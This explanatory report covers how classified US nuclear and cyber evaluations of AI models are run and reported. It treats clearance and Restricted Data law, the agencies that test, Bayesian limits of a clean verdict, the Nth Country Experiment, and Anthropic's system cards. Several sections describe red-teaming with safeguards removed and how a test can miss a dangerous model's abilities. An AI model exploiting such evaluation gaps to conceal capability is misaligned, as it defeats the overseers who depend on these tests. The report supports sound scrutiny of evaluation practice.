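# Public reporting of classified AI model evaluations, and who can verify it

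## Why some AI test results are secret

AI developers usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and publish the findings in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its abilities, tests and safeguards. Most of these tests use public material, so an outside researcher with enough time and money could run similar ones. Tests related to nuclear weapons are the main exception, and tests of hacking at the level of a military or an intelligence service are becoming another. In these two areas, US government staff with security clearances run some of the tests, and the questions, the model's answers and usually the scores stay secret. The public gets a sentence or two in the company's system card or a government announcement, which this report calls the public verdict.

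Much of the work is red teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get something harmful out of the model. They want to measure its uplift, which is how much it improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the tools that person already had. A model gives a would-be bomb maker almost no uplift by repeating a physics textbook available in a library, but it gives a great deal by spotting an error that would have made the bomb fail. A tester has to know what the error is to recognize that kind of help, and US law limits who may have such knowledge about nuclear weapons.

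### Levels, clearances and need to know

A government restricts classified information by law to people who have a clearance and need the information for their work. *Executive Order 13526*, a 2009 presidential order, governs most classified information in the United States and sets three levels. Top Secret is for information whose release could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, Secret is for serious damage, and Confidential is for lesser damage. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce, and that information stays unclassified until an official classifies it.

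Nuclear weapons secrets come under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which uses the same three level names but applies much more widely. Staff at a weapons laboratory therefore have to know both a document's level and its category, meaning the law that makes it secret. *Getting Started With Classified*, a Sandia National Laboratories guide for newcomers, explains that level and category together determine how much protection a document needs.

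A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Most agencies name their clearances after the levels, but the Department of Energy, which is in charge of nuclear weapons information, calls its clearances Q and L. A Q clearance allows access to nuclear weapons secrets up to Top Secret. An L clearance allows access up to Confidential for the most sensitive nuclear information and up to Secret for other kinds.

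Anyone with a clearance, at any level, also needs a job-related reason to see a particular secret. A reactor engineer with a Q clearance has no right to read the transcript of an AI test out of curiosity, and neither does a cleared AI researcher who only wants to check the result.

Controlled unclassified information ranks below the classified levels. An agency may share it only with approved recipients, but they do not need a security clearance. The category matters for AI testing because most people who train and safeguard models have no clearance, and this is about the most sensitive information a government tester can give them.

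### Restricted Data

Congress created Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, the Act continued the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The 1954 Act kept the category. The Energy Department's rules for applying the Act, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, now define Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (in practice plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category.

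Restricted Data is secret from the start and stays secret until an official releases it, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. This is why people describe Restricted Data as secret from birth.

New information on these subjects counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification has ruled on it. The director must consider, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help terrorists or another country develop a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it. The category also cannot be used to hide an error or spare an agency embarrassment, including over a test that went badly.

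The definition contains no exception for private work, so on the usual reading of the Act, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has produced a government secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, however, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party produced outside a government contract. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision, and the department must then announce the ruling in the Federal Register, though it need not reveal details. "Secret from birth" is therefore a less accurate description of private work than of government work. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the principle.

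The definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject of the data, not on who or what produced it. The regulations treat information as facts, data or knowledge, apart from the medium that holds it, and electronic files count as matter that can contain secrets. A correct weapon design would therefore meet the definition whether it came from a language model or a physicist. The consequences would depend on where the model was running. In a government test, such new information would count as Restricted Data until the Office of Classification ruled. On a company's own computers, the output would look more like private work, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would presumably have to intervene. The rules bind "persons", which include individuals, corporations and foreign governments but not software, so any legal duty would presumably fall on whoever ran the model.

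### Why a company cannot do this alone

The Energy Department starts from a list of presumptions, not fixed rules, about which nuclear topics are open and which are secret. Some open topics are close to secret ones, and the difference between them is roughly the difference between an easy exam and a hard one.

| Presumed open | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|
| General descriptions of how nuclear material production works | Details of the critical steps or components in that production |
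| Properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure | Properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where mainly weapon designers would use them |
| Generic effects of nuclear weapons | Detailed designs and specifications of nuclear explosives, including retired ones |

A company without clearances can write as many questions as it likes from the left-hand column, but a model that answers them well has shown only that it knows physics and some history. The uplift that worries governments lies mostly in the right-hand column, in the details that a failed weapons programme got wrong. Only someone who knows those details can write a precise question about them.

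Grading is even harder, because a fluent wrong answer looks like a fluent right one to anyone without the answer key. The rules also prevent a retired weapon designer from giving a quick opinion. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of such information when they find it in the open literature, even if they only suspect that it is secret. Their comments would tell readers which published claims are true, and so would grading a model's answers.

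Even if the company got its questions written and graded, it would need approved premises, approved computers and cleared staff to keep the resulting file of correct answers about nuclear weapons. The questions themselves could also be secret, because the regulations allow classification by compilation, under which items that are harmless individually can become secret as a collection. For example, a list of the forty published facts that the weapons laboratories consider most useful to a bomb maker might well be classified.

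Hiring a few people with security clearances is of limited help to an AI company. They could discuss a secret result only with other cleared people who needed it for their work, which would exclude many of the engineers who would have to fix the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it sought a government partner because the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes nuclear risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

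The argument for secrecy is narrower for hacking tests than for nuclear ones. No equivalent of Restricted Data covers software flaws, so a company can write hacking tests as difficult as its own experts can manage, grade them and publish the scores. But it doesn't have the government's knowledge of what military and intelligence hackers can already do, so it cannot measure its model against that standard. Classifying a hacking test protects that standard. Outsiders have much less to work from when a classified test is nuclear, because the subject itself is secret.

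### Who runs the tests

President Biden divided the testing among federal agencies in a national security memorandum in October 2024. The memorandum gave the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the lead on voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. It gave nuclear risk to the Energy Department. Other agencies were to add classified tests in their own fields, which were also voluntary for the companies.

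The nuclear work fell to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, and the department's national laboratories. *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (Department of Energy, 2024) describes the department's role as leading nuclear and radiological testing of the most advanced models for the whole US government. Under the memorandum, NNSA was to build computing facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data, along with regularly updated automated evaluations and an interface through which human experts could red-team a model. It was also to develop the technical and legal means to move a company's model into these facilities quickly and securely, since the classified information could not be sent to the company.

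The White House also gave NNSA 180 days to complete its first evaluations of an advanced model, which were due within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at a suitable classification level. NNSA was to test the model as received and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might bring out more ability. Each year the Energy Department was to send the President a summary of its findings, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a statement on whether the test methods were adequate.

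The memorandum assigned classified hacking tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid tests of how much a misused model could speed up offensive hacking. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has since taken on a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, although its deputy director would not say which companies take part. For biological and chemical weapons, the memorandum called only for a roadmap towards classified tests and a pilot project at the Energy Department.

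An interagency group connects these efforts: the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its chair is the Commerce Department unit that began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists the founding members:

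- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security and, within it, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the National Institutes of Health, part of the Department of Health and Human Services

As of May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, but NIST does not name the newer ones. Members jointly develop test methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. They can also join CAISI's own evaluations, for which developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

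### How the testing began

Anthropic dates the start of the first classified nuclear test of an AI model to April 2024, when it became the first leading AI developer to have NNSA and the national laboratories evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. In November 2024, Axios also gave April as the starting month in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, and reported that the pilot would run through February 2025. The testers began with Claude 3 Sonnet and planned to spend the remaining months testing its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

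Axios also wondered whether such partnerships would survive the change of president two months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. The testing carried on all the same, under new names and with a stronger emphasis on security. The main dates are these:

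- April 2024: NNSA begins red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to let the AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release.
- October 2024: President Biden issues the memorandum asking for classified tests of hacking, nuclear and radiological risks.
- November 2024: the AI Safety Institute announces the TRAINS Taskforce.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes the institute as CAISI.
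- May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments.
- June 2026: President Trump signs the executive order that the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability and leaves the NSA's director to decide which models count as covered frontier models, those above a classified threshold.

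## How a classified test becomes one public sentence, and what that sentence proves

A result passes through roughly nine stages between the secret test and the public verdict, and the reader loses some information at each. Public documents on AI testing describe some of these stages, and the rest are inferences from how the US government generally handles classified work. The last column of the table shows which stages are documented and which are inferred. The example is a nuclear test.

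| Stage | What drops out | Who decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The kind of attacker, the weapon, and how much help would be serious | NNSA | Partly documented: tests may draw on classified threat information |
| Questions | Topics, wording and answer key | NNSA and the national laboratories | Documented in outline |
| Model version and elicitation | Exact version, state of the safeguards, extra training, tools and time | The company supplies the model, and NNSA chooses how hard to push it | Documented in outline |
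| Transcripts | The model's answers and the testers' follow-up questions | NNSA | Inferred |
| Expert grading | Near misses and disagreements between graders | The cleared experts | Inferred |
| Classified report | Most of the detail behind the conclusion | NNSA | Documented for the yearly summary to the President, inferred for single tests |
| Classification review | Anything the reviewer considers secret | Energy Department reviewers | Inferred |
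| Summary for the company | Anything uncleared staff may not see | The government | Partly documented |
| Public text | Anything the company prefers to leave out | The company, probably after a government check of the wording | The text is public, the drafting inferred |

The threat model is the testers' account of who might misuse the AI and what stops them now. A government with a reactor and a physics institute needs different help from a small group with stolen plutonium, so the same AI model could be useless to the government but valuable to the group. Outsiders struggle even to start on a threat model. When the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies, held workshops on civilian nuclear security in 2025, experts warned that progress was difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information.

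Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, for instance by switching off its safeguards, training it further or letting it attempt a problem many times. The 2024 White House memorandum asked for this only "as appropriate", which gives the testers wide discretion. The public sentence could be the same whether they spent a month on the model or an afternoon. It can also omit when the testing took place. Anthropic unveiled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, as Axios noted, months before NNSA's pilot was due to finish with it, so the full findings came too late for its launch.

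Grading turns a conversation into a mark. An answer may be right in outline but wrong in one number, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether such an answer would help a bomb maker. The report shows only the mark, so readers can't see any such disagreement.

The classified report has a few readers. Under the memorandum, agencies had 30 days after finishing a test to share the results with the AI Safety Institute. The Energy Department's yearly summary to the President includes a statement on test methods, which is the closest thing in the process to a detection rate (the probability that a test flags a model that has the dangerous ability).

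The company writes its public sentence from a summary of the classified report. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main channel for telling a developer that its model could significantly harm public safety, and for recommending what to do about it. For hacking tests, agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" under President Trump's order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Employees who write a system card without a security clearance cannot compare the summary with the full report, so the company could publish a misleading sentence without knowing it.

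### Why even a score can be secret

Test scores alone can reveal sensitive information about building a bomb. Suppose that NNSA graded a model on five steps in building one and published the five scores. The headings alone would show which steps the testers think are hard enough to test. One low score beside four high ones would suggest which step the open literature explains badly, and a weapons programme would learn where to put its best people. A high score would also give anyone with access to the same model some confidence in its answers to similar questions, which is the kind of confirmation that the Energy Department forbids its own cleared staff to give.

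Several scores together can reveal more than each does alone. If two versions of a model agree on everything a reader can think to ask about one step except a single measurement, and the newer version scores higher, its measurement is probably the correct one. With a dozen public models and a dozen scores on the same test, a patient reader has twelve clues to the hidden answer key.

The government made a version of this argument in court in the *Progressive* case. It accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson's analysis of how nuclear secrecy law applies to AI, quotes this passage. In the 2024 memorandum, the government also noted that AI systems can already extract hidden insight from redacted and anonymized data, and asked the defence, energy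 and intelligence agencies to consider this when they update their declassification rules. A reviewer who takes this risk seriously will release fewer numbers.

Reviewers have withheld more than scores. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified documents, found that the Energy Department had withheld the entire list of publicly available publications used in a 1960s bomb-design exercise. This was presumably classification by compilation, in which public items are classified when collected together.

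These are good reasons to withhold scores for individual topics, but much weaker reasons to withhold one overall score rounded to the nearest ten, because a reader would need many such scores and a lot of guesswork to learn anything from them.

### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose the public verdict is that testers found no serious concern. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a reader should take from it. The calculation needs three numbers:

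- The prior, *p*, is the probability that the model is dangerous before anyone tests it. Take 10%.
- The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that the test flags a dangerous model. Take 90% for a good test and 30% for a poor one.
- The false alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that the test flags a harmless model. Take 5%.

The probability that the model is dangerous even though the test cleared it is then:

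*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The good test catches 90 of the dangerous models and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless models and clears the other 855. In total it clears 865 models, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are dangerous. The poor test clears 925 models, of which 70, or about 7.6%, are dangerous.

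The good test lowers the reader's estimate of the danger to about a ninth of its earlier value and the poor test only to three quarters, yet the public verdict is worded the same in both cases. The table repeats the calculation for other priors, with the false alarm rate still at 5%.

| Detection rate | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
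| 60% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 42% |
| 5% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so passing it doesn't change the chance that a model is dangerous. The false alarm rate matters much less than the detection rate. If the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 20%, a model that passed the good test would have a 1.4% chance of being dangerous instead of 1.2%.

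These inputs are invented, as any reader's would have to be, because the test's detection rate is not public. Such figures can sometimes be published even when the subject is nuclear. Anthropic, for example, has published a 94.8% detection rate for a filter it built with NNSA to spot worrying nuclear conversations between users and Claude. That figure does not show how well NNSA's test would detect a dangerous model.

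Anyone who relies on the filter's published 94.8% rate is trusting its builders to have chosen test prompts that resemble what a real bomb maker would type. Anthropic measured the rate on a few hundred prompts it generated from NNSA examples, and NNSA checked the labels. The filter raised no false alarms on those prompts, but on real traffic it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic needed a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, to recognize them as harmless.

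### A sentence that would appear either way

The calculations so far assume that the public sentence depends on the test result, but it may not. A reader needs to compare the probability of seeing the sentence if the model is dangerous with the probability of seeing it if the model is harmless. If the company would print the sentence in both cases, the two probabilities are equal and cancel out of Bayes' rule, so a reader who started at 10% should stay at 10%, however good the test is.

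Now suppose an intermediate case, in which the same reassuring sentence appears half the time even when the good test flags a model. The sentence would accompany 55% of dangerous models (the 10% that the test missed, plus half of the 90% that it caught) and 97.5% of harmless ones. A reader who sees it should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 5.9%, not 1.2%. That is worse than if the company always faithfully reported the results of a test that catches only 50% of dangerous models.

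A company has commercial reasons to prefer a bland sentence, and the government may have security reasons. If the government said publicly that a particular model gives real help with nuclear weapons, people trying to build them would learn which model to use. The worse the result, the stronger the case for hiding it. An agency that wants to hide bad results also has to use the same wording after good ones, because otherwise readers would learn to recognize a bad result from the change in wording.

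When a company reports a classified test in one sentence, it helps to ask what it would have published if the test had gone badly. "The government tested our model" could appear after any result, and so could a statement that the partnership is continuing. System cards vary a good deal in whether their wording depends on the result. If a company had committed not to release a model that failed, the release itself would be evidence that the model passed, but readers would then be relying on that commitment more than on the sentence.

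### What counts as serious, and who decides

"No serious concern" also depends on what the testers regard as serious. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the policy research group AI Now Institute, criticize AI developers for claiming to avoid "catastrophe" without defining the word or attaching a number to it. They take their standard from older safety engineering, in which a safety claim refers to a specific use and an agreed failure rate. At the lowest of the four levels they cite, a protective system may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed, compared with at most 0.01% at the highest. A test for nuclear risks that missed one dangerous model in ten would be at the very bottom of that scale.

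They have a related complaint about red teaming, which in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, often with no defined setting against which to measure the harm. They argue that such probing cannot support a safety claim, and that company secrecy and military classification together make independent scrutiny even harder. Their main subject is AI inside military systems, so the criticism only partly applies to NNSA's work. A weapons laboratory is better placed than almost anyone to judge what help would matter to a bomb maker, and its testers may well have a precise threshold. If they do, the public sentence uses the word "serious" without giving that threshold.

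For the hacking tests, the doubt is about who judges the models. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the June 2026 order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. She argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise could catch an error. The order does give other officials, including the director of NIST, a part in developing the benchmark.

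### Testing a model that never saw the secrets

Heidy Khlaaf also has a more basic objection, that probing a model that never trained on nuclear secrets proves little. Her premise, from the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which she co-wrote, is that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data will carry some representation of that data, and potentially some nuclear capability. A commercial model has presumably never seen such data. If it does badly in a classified test, the reason may be that its training didn't include the secrets, and the result doesn't show that the testers asked the right questions.

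This is a correct criticism of what a clean result proves about the test, and the arithmetic above supports it. The good test and the poor test both clear 95% of harmless models, so if everyone already expected the model to be harmless, its passing doesn't help anyone tell which test it passed. To measure a detection rate, testers need a model they know is dangerous, perhaps one they trained on secret material inside a classified facility.

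A model without secret training data may still be unsafe, because it may combine open facts into something dangerous or work out the missing parts. Zhang and Henderson give two examples of people who did this. Howard Morland, who wrote the article for *The Progressive*, based his account of the hydrogen bomb on interviews and public material. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976, and the government classified his work.

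Neither case is conclusive, since nobody built either device. The claim that Phillips's design was workable comes from Phillips himself. Zhang and Henderson thought the risk would grow as models approached the level of an undergraduate physicist, and the best models are now well past that. Zhang and Henderson want government evaluations to cover AI systems that could do research on their own and use tools to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

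The premise that the model never saw any secrets is also less certain than it looks. Some Restricted Data has probably reached the open internet through leaks or independent work. People with clearances are not allowed to point it out, so a company cannot search its training data for it. The AI Now Institute itself expects the separation between models and secrets to weaken. It argues that OpenAI's work with the national laboratories on nuclear weapons security would require the laboratories to provide secrets, either as training data or as inputs. Giving secrets as inputs to an isolated copy inside a laboratory would not change the public model, but training the public model on them would.

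### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence that people can derive a bomb design from open sources comes from a secret test. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn whether a few capable physicists with no weapons background could do this. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started half-time. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant yield". They received Q clearances because anything they invented would be classified immediately, but they had to avoid all classified information. They requested calculations and experiments in writing, and laboratory staff supplied the results using only openly available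 techniques.

The managers took isolation seriously. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explain that even "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" could have revealed something. The supervising committee also volunteered no information. Dobson, Selden and Frank compare the committee to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

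The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core. A uranium gun-type bomb, the kind used on Hiroshima, would have taken much less time, but they thought implosion had more potential and found it a more appealing problem. They had a first complete design by December 1965 and a final one a year later. Livermore then staged a hypothetical test, in which its staff told the designers to assume the device had been fired and gave them the results. The experiment formally ended on April 10, 1967. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) put the total effort at three man-years. Dobson later said, in an account the National Security Archive repeats, that Frank told the designers the bomb would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

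If that is right, the open literature of the mid-1960s was enough for a bomb design, and a model can't be presumed safe just because its training data contained no secrets. The experiment also suggests how a test might miss the danger. According to Dobson and colleagues, the recruits arrived with no training in hydrodynamics or neutron diffusion theory, so a quiz on bomb design in May 1964 would have wrongly indicated that neither was a threat. They were dangerous because they could work the problem out over two and a half years, with computers and a support staff. A classified test that only asks a model questions would miss the same ability, and readers of the public verdict could not tell whether the testers had given the model enough time and tools to derive anything.

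That doesn't mean a model, or any three other physicists, could do the same. Frank suggested that not just any three could have, because Livermore hired selectively and these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. The exercise also left out producing plutonium, which the Archive considers the most significant barrier to a bomb.

Livermore treated two facts as unclassified: the experiment had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. Almost any further detail was Secret Restricted Data, although all of it came from public material. One listener suggested marking the briefing "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

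The reports the government has since released contain many deletions. In his preface, Frank says he will summarize the conclusions in two statements, but both are deleted. Most of the design and the results of the hypothetical test are also missing, so outsiders cannot check the yield or find out how close the design came to failing. The reviewers' deletions are also inconsistent. The Archive has appealed those in the 1969 report, arguing that some may cover information already released from the 1967 report.

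Dobson and Selden also wrote a security appendix listing possible leaks they had noticed in the open literature and inside the laboratory. Reviewers removed its substance. Without it, no outsider can judge whether the physicists used only open sources, which the whole finding depends on.

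## What company system cards say about nuclear tests

NNSA's testing began with Anthropic's models, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, doesn't report a verdict. Section 7.2.2 covers nuclear and radiological weapons in five sentences. Anthropic runs no tests of its own in this area. Since February 2024 it has had a formal partnership with NNSA, which evaluates its models. Anthropic uses the results to develop safeguards but does not publish them. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance". The section also presents the partnership as a sign of Anthropic's commitment to rigorous outside testing.

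This is more candid than a vague reassurance, because it discloses that results exist and that Anthropic is withholding them, without suggesting that Opus 4 passed. But the five sentences leave out basic facts about the test. They refer to Anthropic's models in general, so NNSA may have tested Opus 4, Sonnet 4, both, or only some earlier model. They also omit the date of any test and whether NNSA finished before the launch.

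The starting date is also slightly unclear. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* dates the partnership to April 2024, two months later than the card does. One date may refer to a signed agreement and the other to the first test.

Six months later, the same five sentences appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, except that Anthropic had removed a stray second "internally" from the first sentence and added a link to its article on the nuclear safeguards. The model had changed more than the text. In a trial that asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, those using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, compared with 0.498 for those using Opus 4, although the later group had more time. Readers cannot tell from the nuclear paragraph whether the model's nuclear ability also rose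 or stayed flat. Text reprinted for each new model is almost as uninformative as the sentence described earlier, which would appear whatever the test had found.

### Biology in the same cards

The Claude 4 card has about thirteen pages on biological weapons. The most useful part describes a controlled trial that measured how much the model helped people draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to work. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

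Anthropic judged that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The group without Claude scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

An outsider can check the headline number by dividing the group scores, since 63 divided by 25 is about 2.5. That is below 2.8, which Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered it close enough to justify stronger safeguards for Opus 4. A critic could call that decision excessive, or could call it the least Anthropic should have done, citing the error margins of 13 percentage points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. With a score of 63% for Opus 4, the uplift would be more than five times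 if the control group's true average were 12%, the bottom of its range, and about 1.7 times if it were 38%, the top. The groups are too small for the trial to settle whether Opus 4's true uplift is above or below 2.8.

Anthropic itself said that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and practical lab skills. On a separate set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

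The Opus 4.5 card reports results closer to a warning level. Before the virus trial, Anthropic had registered two results that it would treat as important warnings: an uplift of more than two times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. It reported an uplift of 1.97 times and an average of 5.8 failures, so readers can see that the uplift was only 0.03 below the first warning level. They can also see that participants had four days, while those in the Opus 4 trial had two, which makes the trials harder to compare. Anthropic dealt with this by comparing each group with a control group that had the same amount of time.

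Published numbers also make mistakes easier to find and correct. In September 2025, Anthropic fixed wrong figures for a coding test in the Claude 4 card and noted the change on page 2.

Anthropic withholds some biology thresholds and results from publication because it considers them too sensitive, but it shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models before release. Those partners can therefore compare the public account with the full one. Anthropic can't make that comparison for NNSA's nuclear evaluations, because it receives only a summary of the results.

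Government involvement alone doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, spent at least two or three days within a one-week window actively probing Opus 4.5 for dangerous biological help. Readers can use even this modest detail to judge how hard the testers tried. Publishing how long testers probed a model for nuclear help would reveal nothing about how to build a bomb.

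The secrecy of nuclear information does not explain every gap in these cards. The section on chemical weapons was just as short in 2025, although no equivalent of Restricted Data covers chemistry. Anthropic ran no specific chemical tests of its own and said it was giving priority to biology. In the Claude 4 card, it added that it drew on analysis by the American and British government institutes, but it did not give their findings. Some of the missing detail about nuclear weapons may also reflect the company's priorities as well as the law.

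### A verdict by implication

The 2025 cards did contain one kind of verdict that covered nuclear weapons, at least on paper. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's voluntary rules for handling dangerous abilities, set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together:

- **CBRN-3:** the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
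- **CBRN-4:** the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop them, for instance by designing new weapons or removing technical barriers.

Anthropic committed to having matching safeguards in place before it deployed a model that had crossed a threshold. If its tests could not show that a model was below the first threshold, CBRN-3, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4, so it released the model under its ASL-3 Standard, a stronger set of protections against misuse and theft. It did rule out CBRN-4 for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

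The definition of CBRN-4 clearly covers a state with a struggling nuclear programme. If NNSA had told Anthropic that Opus 4 would substantially help such a state, the company could not honestly have ruled out CBRN-4. The rating was therefore some evidence that the model would not give that much help, provided that NNSA had tested it in time, that NNSA's high-level summary reported any concerning results clearly, and that Anthropic followed its own policy.

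It was probably weak evidence, because the reasons Anthropic gave were almost entirely biological. The Opus 4.5 card describes CBRN-4 as lifting a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. It acknowledges that the model was less clearly below the threshold than Anthropic would have liked, partly because restrictions on access to information limited the company's understanding of possible attackers and of which abilities would matter to them. The card also states that Anthropic relies on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't explain how their assessments affected the rating, so NNSA's findings may have been decisive or may have played no part.

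### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Even this indirect evidence became harder to find after February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The policy no longer has a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research.

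The policy's list of changes describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't mention the removal. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund also found no explanation in the policy. They speculate that Anthropic may have come to think nuclear and radiological risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy does define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, but Anthropic doesn't use that definition to explain why nuclear weapons are missing.

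One of the remaining thresholds, on research, could still apply in principle. It covers systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development. A model that did the work of a national weapons laboratory would presumably qualify. For now, though, Anthropic's tests for this threshold cover only the ability to speed up AI research. The threshold is also much higher than the old ones, since a model could be very useful to a small weapons programme without replacing a large team of leading scientists.

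Anthropic also changed what it promised. Williams and Freund explain that the older policy implied the company would pause development or deployment if it could not keep the risk acceptable, although a footnote let it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. A reader of that policy could argue that Anthropic would not have released a model with a terrible nuclear result unless it had the right safeguards. Version 3.0 does not support that argument, because it drops the implied pause and has no nuclear threshold.

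None of this proves that Anthropic has stopped considering nuclear risk. The policy covers only the company's highest priorities and leaves legal duties to separate compliance documents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, counts expert-level help with nuclear weapons among catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations at the same time, yet it continued to publish detailed results of its hacking tests.

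### Redacted and omitted findings

Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the new policy to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main tool for this is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months and which covers all of its models, whereas a system card covers one release. The report explains how Anthropic weighs abilities, safeguards and possible misuse together, and gives an overall rating for each risk.

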